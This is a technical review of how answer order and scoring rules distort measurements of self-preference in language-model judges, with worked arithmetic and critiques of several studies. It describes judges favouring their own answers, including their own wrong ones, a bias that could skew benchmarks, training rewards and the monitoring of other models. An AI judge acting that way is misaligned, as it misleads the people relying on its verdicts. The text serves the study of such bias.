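# How answer order and pairing change measured self-preference in language-model judges

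## How a comparison test measures self-preference, and where order enters

A language-model judge is a language model used to assess text, usually text that another model wrote. The judge receives a question, one or more answers to it and instructions about what makes an answer good. It returns a score, a ranking or the name of a winner. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of an open-ended reply's quality.

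Language-model judges are now used at several stages of developing and testing models, as *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes. They rank models on benchmarks. For example, *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge for its leaderboard. In training, a judge's verdicts label the examples a new model learns from or supply the reward it is trained to maximize. In safety work, judges flag harmful output.

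Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer more than the answer's quality warrants. On a benchmark, it would lift the judge's own model above its rivals. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that it could also contaminate training and the monitoring of other models. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) concentrates on the worst case, in which a judge prefers its own wrong or unsafe answer to a correct one.

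### From verdicts to a score

Most tests of self-preference compare pairs of answers. The experimenter takes a question, an answer that the judging model wrote earlier (the own answer) and an answer from another model or a person (the opponent answer). The experimenter puts both answers in one prompt, one in the first slot and the other in the second, normally without naming who wrote them, and asks the judge which is better. Some prompts require the judge to name a winner (a forced choice), but many allow a tie.

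The self-preference score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. If the experimenter can read the probability that the judge assigns to each possible verdict, the score can instead be the average probability it gives to its own answer. For example, if a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another, counting wins yields a score of 100%, and averaging yields 75%.

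Neither number measures bias. A model that writes better answers than its opponent ought to pick them, so a high score may be entirely deserved. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a gold label, a verdict on each pair from some other source, such as an answer key, human graders or other models. Roytburg and colleagues then define the bias as a subtraction:

bias = self-preference score − share of pairs in which the own answer really is better

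If the gold label favours the judge's own answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks its own answer in 55 of those 60 and in 15 of the 40 where the opponent's answer is better, its score is 70% and its bias is 10 points. Those 10 points are the 15 undeserved wins minus the 5 deserved wins that the judge failed to award. Roytburg and colleagues call a vote for the judge's own answer legitimate when it matches the gold label and illegitimate when it does not.

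A judge's raw win rate can mislead because it reflects the quality of the judge's answers as well as any self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in shuffled order and without being told which model wrote which. When each ranking is treated as a set of head-to-head contests, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so for only 18.8%. But the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers best by a wide margin and Qwen's worst. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. By this measure both judges favoured themselves, Opus by 0.97 of a position and Qwen by 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest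 gap, 2.94 positions, although its win rate of 89.5% was lower than Opus's. These gaps show only how far each judge departs from the other models, because the physicians' review is unfinished and doctors may not agree with the panel.

### Two orders, four outcomes

The second complication is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a position whatever answer is in it. It arises only when a judge sees several answers in one prompt, because one of them has to come first. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this bias, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, found such stand-alone scores hard to interpret because they did not map neatly from one rating scale to another.

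To detect position bias, the experimenter runs each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers for the second run. The judge's own answer comes first in the forward order and second in the backward order. Under forced choice, each pair then has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Forward order (own answer first) | Backward order (own answer second) | Type of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer twice | first slot | second slot | order-consistent |
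| Opponent answer twice | second slot | first slot | order-consistent |
| First slot twice | first slot | first slot | order reversal |
| Second slot twice | second slot | second slot | order reversal |

In an order reversal, the judge picks the same slot after the answers are swapped, so its preferred answer changes. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, call a lean towards the first slot "primacy" and a lean towards the second "recency". A single reversal is weak evidence of either, because a judge may answer an identical prompt differently on two occasions. An excess of reversals towards one slot is better evidence.

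Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the number of pairs with each outcome, in the order of the table, and *N* for their total. The self-preference score is then

- (*a* + *c*) / *N* in the forward order,
- (*a* + *d*) / *N* in the backward order,
- (2*a* + *c* + *d*) / 2*N* over both orders together.

The same verdicts can give four different self-preference scores. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks its own answer both times in 40 pairs, the opponent's both times in 20, whichever answer comes first in 30, and whichever comes second in 10. Its score is 70% when its own answer comes first (the forward score) and 50% when it comes second (the backward score). Averaging the two gives 60%, while discarding the 40 pairs where the verdict changed with the order gives 40 out of 60, or 67%.

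The gap between the forward and backward scores is (*c* − *d*) / *N*, here 20 points, and it measures the judge's lean towards the first slot. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) offers a related check: when every pair runs in both orders, each slot should win half of all verdicts. In the example, the first slot wins 60%. Neither check detects an order effect when *c* and *d* are equal, even if the judge reverses its verdict on most pairs. Reporting all four counts avoids this problem.

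### Fixed, random and swapped order

A judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of content, is not influenced by authorship. Yet it would get a self-preference score of 100% if the experimenter always put its own answer first, 0% if its own answer always came second, and 50% if every pair ran in both orders.

Random order is the remedy that requires fewer judgments. The experimenter shows each pair once and tosses a coin to decide the position of the judge's own answer. The expected score is again 50%, but the score in any single test will vary by chance. With 100 pairs the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a score of 58% would not be unusual, and a reader could mistake it for mild self-preference. The standard error shrinks slowly as the test grows, to 3.5 points at 200 pairs and half a point at 10,000.

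A fixed order, then, builds the slot effect into the score, and no number of extra pairs will remove it. Random order turns the slot effect into noise, which more pairs do reduce. Full swapping cancels the slot effect within each pair, and it alone lets the experimenter sort the pairs into the four outcomes. (Random order still permits a rough check, since one can compare the own answer's win rate in the pairs where it came first with its win rate in the rest.)

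*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) points out that swapping the order takes two model calls per comparison, which may not be the best use of them. For example, 200 calls could cover 100 questions in both orders or 200 questions once each. Swapping is clearly better for the judge that always picks the first answer, but covering more questions may be more useful for a judge with hardly any position bias.

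A score of 50% across both orders also does not show that a judge is impartial. A judge that always picks the first answer gets that score, and so does one that reads carefully and prefers its own answer in exactly half of the pairs, in either order. A judge may also slightly favor its own answers but favor the first slot so strongly that position decides every verdict, and it would still score 50%. Position bias can therefore hide self-preference as well as look like it, and swapping the order corrects only the false appearance of self-preference.

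### The two papers of 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced into the literature both position bias and self-preference, then called self-enhancement bias. The paper tested whether model judges could stand in for people. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

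To measure position bias, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. Because GPT-3.5 wrote both answers, self-preference could not favour either one. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders for 65.0% of the questions, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot in 75.0% of cases and the second in none. When the team renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining bias favoured the second slot. Much of its apparent preference for the first slot was therefore a preference for the label "Assistant A".

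Zheng and colleagues proposed showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. If the verdict changes with the order, the result is a tie. They mentioned random order as a more aggressive option for large tests. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares systems for answering questions from retrieved documents, uses the stricter two-order rule.

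The 2023 paper's findings on self-preference were far less conclusive. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled study would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

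Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found a starker effect of order in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. Their judges scored each of two answers from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won. In one comparison, ChatGPT judged its own answers to 80 questions against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

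The result is a poor measure of self-preference because it depends heavily on answer order. With its own answer always second, ChatGPT would have rated that answer as good as or better than Vicuna's on 97.5% of questions, and with its own answer always first, on only 17.5%. The average is 57.5%, but it deserves little weight because the verdict changed with the order on 66 of the 80 questions.

GPT-4, by contrast, favoured the first slot. Swapping the answers changed its result on 37 of the 80 questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 4 when it compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B. Those four changes offset one another, so Vicuna won 92.5% in both orders. Zheng and colleagues also found that consistency depended on the quality gap: GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when GPT-3.5 faced Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when GPT-3.5 faced the much weaker LLaMA-13B. This makes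 self-preference harder to measure, because the slot matters most in close pairs, where a small preference for the judge's own answer could also change the verdict.

The prompts in both papers told the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but order still affected its verdicts. Wang and colleagues averaged each answer's scores over both positions and compared the results with human verdicts. Six GPT-4 judgments in a single order matched the human majority 60.9% of the time, while three in each order matched it 62.5% of the time. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains amount to only one to three of the 80 questions, so the main reason to swap the order is that verdicts can reverse when it changes.

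All of these judges are obsolete, and there is some reason to expect newer models to be less affected by answer order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the correct option in multiple-choice questions affected the largest models much less than the smallest, and hardly affected models that reason at length before answering. Those questions have one right answer, though, whereas a comparison of two competent essays may not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models as judges and reports that, when the answers were swapped, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%.

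Judges also differ in which slot they favor. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-affected pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 in swapped comparisons of summaries. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first. If an experimenter always put the judge's own answer second, the slot would inflate Haiku's self-preference score far more than DeepSeek's, and anyone comparing the two models would mistake that gap for a difference in self-preference.

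## Averaging or discarding reversed verdicts: the news-summary experiments

Showing each pair in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on position, but the experimenter still has to decide how to score them. This decision mattered a great deal in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), because two of the three judges reversed more than half of their verdicts when the order changed. The paper examined whether models favour their own writing because they recognize it, as a possible explanation for the self-preference that earlier papers had reported.

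The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B each summarized the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The same models also acted as judges. Each saw an article, its own summary and one by another model or a person, with no authors named, and had to answer "1" or "2".

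To score a comparison, the researchers read the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. They then averaged the judge's probability for its own summary over both orders and the whole collection.

GPT-4 reversed 25% of its verdicts when the two summaries swapped positions, GPT-3.5 reversed 58%, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. These widely quoted rates combine two tasks, one in which the judge chose the summary it preferred and one in which it was asked to identify the summary it had written. On the preference task alone, GPT-4 reversed 8.8% of its verdicts on CNN/DailyMail and 22.8% on XSUM.

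### One set of verdicts, several scores

Panickssery and colleagues used the averaged probability as their main score. As an alternative, they labelled the reversed pairs "ambiguous" and looked only at the rest. The last column of the table below, calculated from their counts, shows the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge chose its own summary.

| Judge and collection | Own summary twice | Other summary twice | Reversed | Averaged probability | Reversals discarded |
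|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 59.3% | 18.0% | 22.8% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 87.7% | 3.4% | 8.8% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 30.2% | 12.0% | 57.8% | 58.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 15.1% | 33.2% | 51.7% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 13.0% | 11.5% | 75.5% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.0% | 0.1% | about 100% | 50.5% | no usable pairs |

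Discarding reversed verdicts raises GPT-3.5's self-preference score on XSUM from 58% to 72%. On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the other summaries, it lowers the score from 43% to 31%.

Simple arithmetic explains both movements. Suppose each reversal counts as half a win. GPT-3.5 then scores 30.2 + 28.9 = 59.1% on XSUM, which is 9.1 points above an even split. Discarding the reversals leaves the difference between wins and losses as it was, but spreads it over fewer pairs:

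distance from 50% after discarding = distance from 50% with half credit ÷ share of pairs kept

Here, 9.1 ÷ 0.422 is 21.6 points above 50%, or 71.6%. The rule holds for any judge, so a reader who knows how many pairs a filter removed can undo its effect on the score. The averaged probabilities in the table are all within about two points of the half-credit score.

Most other ways of handling reversals also amount to half credit. Calling a reversed pair a tie, as Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the same score if a tie is worth half a win. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to pick the best of several candidate solutions, awards the win at random when the verdict changes with the order. The random choice adds noise but doesn't change the expected score.

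*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of models' research ideas, argues against averaging reversed verdicts because averaging across both orders hides the judge's failure to settle the comparison. The benchmark reports these pairs separately. It also counts the two runs of a pair as one observation, because counting them as two would double the apparent sample size. By that reasoning, 100 pairs judged in both orders give 100 observations, and the error bars should be based on that number.

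Averaged probabilities can show a preference that win counts miss when a verdict reverses. Suppose a judge leans towards the second slot and gives its own answer a probability of 0.4 when it comes first and 0.9 when it comes second. The verdict reverses, but the average of 0.65 still favours the judge's own answer. Panickssery and colleagues also noted in the first version of their paper that when a judge picks the second option both times, only the averaged probabilities still distinguish the two answers numerically.

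Their third method avoided order effects by showing the judge one summary at a time. The judge rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. They then divided the rating of the judge's own summary by the sum of the two summaries' ratings. On XSUM, GPT-4's score by this method was 51.0% against GPT-3.5, 53.4% against Llama 2 and 59.6% against the human summaries. Llama 2's scores were all within 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

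These figures are on a different scale from the 70.5% found in paired comparisons, so their lower values do not show weaker self-preference. If a judge rated its own summary 4 and the other one 3 on every article, this formula would give 4/7, or 57%. If the same judge used those ratings to choose between the summaries directly, it would pick its own every time and score 100%. Even ratings of 5 and 1 would give only 83%, the formula's maximum. Single ratings can show which way a judge leans without any slot effect, but the size of that preference can't be judged on the scale used for paired comparisons.

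### What averaging hides and discarding exaggerates

A small mathematical model shows how inaccurate these rules can be. It uses log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, so zero means an even chance. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Let *s* be the own answer's advantage on this scale, whether it comes from quality or from self-preference, and let *b* be the advantage of the first slot. (Here *b* is a strength, not a count of pairs.) The judge then picks its own answer with probability

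- σ(*s* + *b*) when that answer comes first,
- σ(*s* − *b*) when it comes second.

A judge with a modest own-answer advantage (*s* = 0.5) and a strong bias towards the first answer (*b* = 3) would pick its own answer 97.1% of the time when it comes first and 7.6% when it comes second, an average of 52.3%. Without position bias, the same judge would pick its own answer 62.2% of the time, so averaging hides about ten of the twelve percentage points by which that rate exceeds 50%.

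This happens because the same advantage changes a probability less when it is already close to 0% or 100%. An advantage of 0.5 shifts the probability by twelve percentage points when the contest is otherwise even, but by only two or three when the slot has nearly decided the verdict. Averaging the two orders cancels the direction of the slot's effect, but other advantages still change the result less than they would in an even contest.

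Discarding reversed verdicts errs the other way. If the two runs are independent, the judge's own answer wins both with probability σ(*s* + *b*) × σ(*s* − *b*), which is 7.4%, and the opponent's answer wins both with probability 2.7%. The filter therefore keeps about 10% of the pairs, and the judge's own answer wins 73.1% of those.

That last figure does not depend on *b*. When *p* = σ(*x*), the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) equal e^*x*, and the odds of two independent events multiply. So

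P(own answer twice) / P(opponent answer twice) = e^(*s* + *b*) × e^(*s* − *b*) = e^(2*s*)

and the own answer's share of the surviving pairs is e^(2*s*) / (1 + e^(2*s*)), which is σ(2*s*). With *s* = 0.5 this is σ(1), or 73.1%. The filter doubles the own answer's advantage in log-odds because it demands two wins in a row. It would do so even for a judge with no position bias whose verdicts merely vary from run to run.

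Averaging the log-odds avoids both errors. The two runs have log-odds of *s* + *b* and *s* − *b*, so their mean is *s*. In the example, the mean is (3.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 0.5, which converts back to a probability of 62.2%.

| Slot advantage *b* | Own answer first | Own answer second | Averaged probability | Pairs kept by the filter | Score after the filter | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
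| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 53.0% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 42.2% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% | 10.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

The recovery is exact only if the model is right. The example assumes that every pair has the same *s* and that the slot adds the same amount whatever the answers are. The method also needs the judge's probabilities, which many commercial services do not disclose, and it is sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. A shift from 0.999 to 0.9999 hardly alters an average of probabilities but adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Where only verdicts are available, a statistical model fitted to many pairs at once can estimate *s* and *b*.

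*SCOPE* (2026) runs both orders and combines the preference probabilities to decide which verdicts are safe to accept. The pull towards 50% is useful there because it marks a judge's contradictory verdicts as uncertain. In a test of self-preference, however, the same pull hides the preference the experimenter wants to measure.

### When the judge does not toss a coin

The formula σ(2*s*) treats each verdict as a weighted coin toss. Many experiments remove most of this randomness, either by setting the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) to zero or by taking the more probable answer as the verdict. The counts of reversed pairs in the news-summary experiment use the second method.

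A deterministic judge picks its own answer in the first slot if *s* + *b* > 0 and in the second slot if *s* − *b* > 0. With *b* = 3, its own answer wins in both slots only if *s* is above 3 and loses in both only if *s* is below −3. For values in between, the verdict reverses when the order is swapped. The filter therefore keeps only pairs in which the difference between the answers is larger than the effect of the slot. If every pair had *s* = 0.5, the filter would discard them all, which is roughly what happened with Llama 2 on CNN/DailyMail.

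In practice, *s* varies from one article to the next. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With no slot effect, the judge's own answer wins 60% of pairs. With *b* = 1, the filter keeps 63% of pairs, and the own answer wins 64% of those. With *b* = 3, the filter keeps only 15%, and the own answer wins 73% of those, while counting each reversal as half a win would give 53%. The distribution of *s* is the same in all three cases, so the filter exaggerates self-preference more as the slot effect grows. For coin-toss verdicts, the exaggeration was constant.

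Newer judges also reverse their verdicts more often on close pairs, as GPT-4 did in 2023. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare pairs drawn from 200 school texts, which teachers had rated for ease of understanding, in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B did so on 9% and 46%.

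Brocai and Becker consider this fairly harmless. A reversal on a close pair often reflects indecision, and mistakes there do little damage to an overall ranking. That is a fair argument about rankings, but it does not carry over to self-preference, because the filter removes the very pairs that a small self-preference could tip. (The texts were all written by people, so their experiment did not test self-preference itself.)

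The same paper also reports that a judge's preferred slot can change from one task to another. GPT-5.4-mini reversed 20% of its verdicts on the school texts and 27% on a set of student essays. Of those reversals, 97% favored the first slot on the school texts, but only 3% did on the essays. An experimenter therefore cannot measure *b* once for a judge and reuse the figure for other tasks.

### The comparison with human readers

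To check the quality of the summaries, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 people with humanities degrees to compare them. They used 50 articles from each collection and collected three votes on every pair. GPT-4's summaries won 57% of the votes against GPT-3.5's and 63% against Llama 2's. GPT-3.5's summaries won 58% against Llama 2's.

The researchers used these figures to argue that self-preference was disproportionate. People ranked the three models in the expected order but saw much smaller differences between them than the judges' scores implied, especially GPT-4's. GPT-4 chose its own summary about 91% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, and no human win rate was close to that.

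For GPT-4, the gap does not depend on how reversals are scored, because GPT-4 had so few. However, a human win rate reflects how much readers disagree as well as how much better one summary is. Suppose GPT-4's summary were slightly better on every article, and each reader had a 57% chance of preferring it. Its human win rate would be 57%, while a perfectly accurate judge would pick it every time and look hugely biased. The overall scores also include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the hired readers did not assess and where every judge favoured itself most.

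The comparison fails for Llama 2. Its summaries won 37% of the human votes against GPT-4's and 42% against GPT-3.5's, or about 40% on average, while its averaged score on CNN/DailyMail was 50.5%. The difference suggests ten points of self-preference, but Llama 2 reversed practically every verdict on that dataset when the order of the summaries was swapped. Its position bias had pulled the score up towards 50%, as it would for any judge whose answers are worse than its rivals'.

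The first version of the paper had no human ratings and relied on the judges' scores instead. If two judges agreed about which summaries were better, the scores they gave themselves against each other should add up to 1. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1 and inferred that on some articles each judge preferred its own summary. The published version keeps this as indirect evidence, but it is weak when one judge is position-bound. If GPT-4 rightly prefers its own summaries to Llama 2's 70% of the time, and Llama 2 always picks the same slot and so scores 50%, the sum is 1.2 even though neither judge has favoured itself.

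Roytburg and colleagues later re-ran the test, controlling for how hard each article was to judge. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then no longer appeared to favor their own summaries in comparisons those summaries had lost.

### Training a judge to recognize its own summaries

The larger claim in the paper concerned self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other people's. Before any special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% after fine-tuning, a short course of extra training, on 500 examples. As recognition rose, self-preference rose with it, roughly in a straight line, and the researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference. (They also tried putting false author labels on the summaries.)

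The researchers also tested other explanations. If fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, they would deserve more votes, but judges gave them an average score of only 0.46 against the originals. To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels.

Fine-tuning also sharply reduced order reversals, which by itself changes an averaged score. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 when it was fine-tuned on XSUM articles and judged others from the same collection. The last column is again calculated from the counts.

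| Training examples | Reversed | Averaged probability | Reversals discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8% | 58.2% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 65.7% | 72.2% |
| 500 | 9.4% | 89.8% | 93.9% |

The score rises steadily from the first examples onward when reversed verdicts are averaged, but shows no clear change until the judge has seen 500 examples when they are discarded. The first two examples move the averaged and filtered scores in opposite directions. The deterministic model predicts this if the slot effect shrinks while the judge's opinion of the summaries stays the same, because the averaged score then rises towards its true level and the filtered score falls towards it. The smaller numbers of examples may have done little except weaken the slot effect, but the jump at 500 appears under both rules and is too large for that explanation.

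The copy of GPT-3.5 trained to count vowels in XSUM summaries reversed only 6% of its verdicts, so its self-preference score is nearly the same with averaging (59.8%) as with discarding (60.3%). Before training, the score was 58.2% with averaging and 71.6% with discarding. Vowel training therefore appears to have raised self-preference slightly if reversed verdicts are averaged, but to have cut it by 11 points if they are discarded.

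The straight line calls for some caution for the same reason. The recognition scores are also averages over two orders, so a strong slot effect pulls both scores towards 50%, and a weaker one pulls them less. Models that differed only in position bias would therefore tend to fall along a line. The copy trained to always answer "1" scored exactly 50% on both measures, so it fell on the line even though its answers reflected neither recognition nor preference.

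Position bias cannot explain the many points that lie far from the centre, but a simpler habit might. The recognition and preference prompts are very similar, and both require the answer "1" or "2". After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, it scored 17% on recognition and 19% on preference for that dataset. It seems to have applied the length rule to both questions. A model trained to pick its own summary could likewise have picked it in answer to both questions, in which case the rise in "preference" would only be the trained answer repeated.

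### A filter for confidence as well as order

A 2025 news-summary experiment discarded low-confidence verdicts as well as reversed ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 100-word summaries of 1,000 articles in both orders. The researchers kept a pair only if the judge chose the same summary both times and its average confidence across the two orders was at least 0.7. By this measure, Llama preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's 77.5% of the time.

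They called that disproportionate because Llama scored slightly below GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. MMLU does not test summarizing, so it cannot establish whose summaries were better. The confidence threshold also removes many of the close verdicts that had stayed the same when the order was swapped. The 77.5% covers only the articles on which Llama's confidence met the threshold, and a figure for all 1,000 might be much closer to 50%.

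The experiment aimed to change the preference by altering the model's internal activity. The researchers took the difference between Llama's internal activity when it chose its own summary and when it chose the other, and added or subtracted that difference while the model judged. Adding it switched about 85% of the verdicts that had favored GPT-3.5, and subtracting it switched about 26% of those that had favored Llama. The starting verdicts were all firm and consistent across answer orders, so almost any disturbance could only make them less stable. A comparison with an unrelated disturbance of equal strength would show how much of the switching was related to authorship.

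### Disguising the judge's answer

If judges favour text they recognize as their own, disguising the text should weaken the preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a reason, then judged pairs of these answers at temperature zero. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, so the answer key determines the gold label.

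Mahbub and Feng also ran each pair in both orders and dropped every verdict that changed. Their paper charts the share of verdicts dropped but doesn't give the percentages. The more capable judges had fewer verdicts dropped, so, as Mahbub and Feng acknowledge, the judges' results rest on somewhat different sets of pairs. Since the verdicts were deterministic, the remaining pairs should be those in which the judge's preference for one answer outweighed the effect of order.

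Among those pairs, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a win rate of 73%, compared with 66% under the answer key. The weaker models underestimated their own win rates. The strongest judges were the most accurate overall, but their accuracy fell furthest on the "harmful" cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right.

The first disguise was slight. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. All five judges became more accurate on the harmful cases. So did four additional ones:

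| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

To test whether the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng gave the same edited answers to judges that had not written them. Those judges' preferences moved much less. They also collected 2,500 human judgments on 500 answers before and after the edit, and found no difference in quality. These controls make it likely that the edit interfered with something specific to the judge's own text.

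The edit improved judging less than it appears to in the table. When cases in which the judge's own answer was right are also counted, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The edit seems to have made DeepSeek-V3 less likely to choose its own answers, whether or not they were right.

The edits could also have changed which pairs the filter kept. For example, in 100 harmful cases, a judge might pick its own wrong answer twice in 42, pick the right answer twice in 18, and reverse its verdict in the other 40. Its accuracy after filtering would be 18 out of 60, or 30%. If the synonyms weakened its own answer slightly, so that 6 of the 42 became reversals and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to 18 out of 54, or 33%, even though the judge still picked the right answer twice in only 18 cases. Three of the four gains in the table are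 about this size.

This would still be a reduction in self-preference, since six wrong answers no longer win in both orders. But filtered accuracy does not distinguish a judge that has become undecided from one that now picks the right answer. If the researchers applied the filter again after each edit, as their general procedure implies, the accuracies before and after the edit also come from different sets of pairs. Counting each reversal as half correct would keep every pair in the comparison. It would be better still to count how many verdicts moved between the judge's own answer, the opponent's answer and reversal.

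For the second disguise, each judge paraphrased its opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference and self-recognition both rose, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further. They concluded that when style no longer separates the answers, the judge relies on content and chooses the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own.

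That explanation is plausible, and a further test partly supports it. The researchers paired the judge's chosen option with the opponent's reasoning, and the opponent's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more willing to pick the opponent's correct option when their own reasoning accompanied it, so style still had some influence. In most cases, though, they kept their original option.

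The filter might also have contributed. The judge may find two answers in the same style harder to tell apart, so their order would decide more verdicts and the filter would discard more pairs. The remaining pairs would be those where the judge disagreed most firmly with its opponent, and in harmful cases a judge that disagrees with its opponent is wrong. Comparing the share of pairs discarded before and after paraphrasing would show how much this mattered.

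## Separating order effects from random variation: repeated and swapped trials

A judge may change its verdict after a swap because the order changed or because its verdicts vary randomly between runs. One run in each order can't separate these causes, so the experimenter also needs to repeat the same prompt without swapping the answers. If verdicts change much more often after a swap than after a repeat, order is affecting them.

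Repeating the same prompt will settle a verdict that varies at random, because a majority will eventually show which answer the judge favours. But if the verdict depends on order, repetition won't help, because the judge will keep picking the same slot.

Several recent tests include both repeated and swapped trials. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (*Will the Judge Flip?*, 2026) selected 100 pairs in advance and showed them to four small open models with output randomness switched off. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which examines judges of edited images, qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap and on 10.5% after an identical repeat.

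A judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be biased by answer order. The judge in *MEDit-Bench* (2026) compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, and its repeated runs were highly consistent. Yet the human-edited video won 55.6% of the time when it came first and only 20.2% when it came second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 judges for both repeat reliability and position bias, and found that two were high in both. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a repeat reliability of 0.992, the highest in the group, but the first slot's share of the wins it awarded was 19 points away from an even split.

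Swapping the answers without repeating trials can't separate order effects from random variation. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) defined position bias as one minus the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Their 20 judges were consistent on 49.2% of pairs on average, so the average bias was 50.8%. They ran the judges at temperature zero but warned that models can return different ratings even then, so without repeats we can't tell how much of the 50.8% came from order.

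### Three measures of a judge's consistency

Shi and colleagues measured the effects of repeats and swaps separately, in a study of 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, and DevBench, which covers software design. Judges compared each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, written by Vicuna-13B for MT-Bench and by a human for DevBench.

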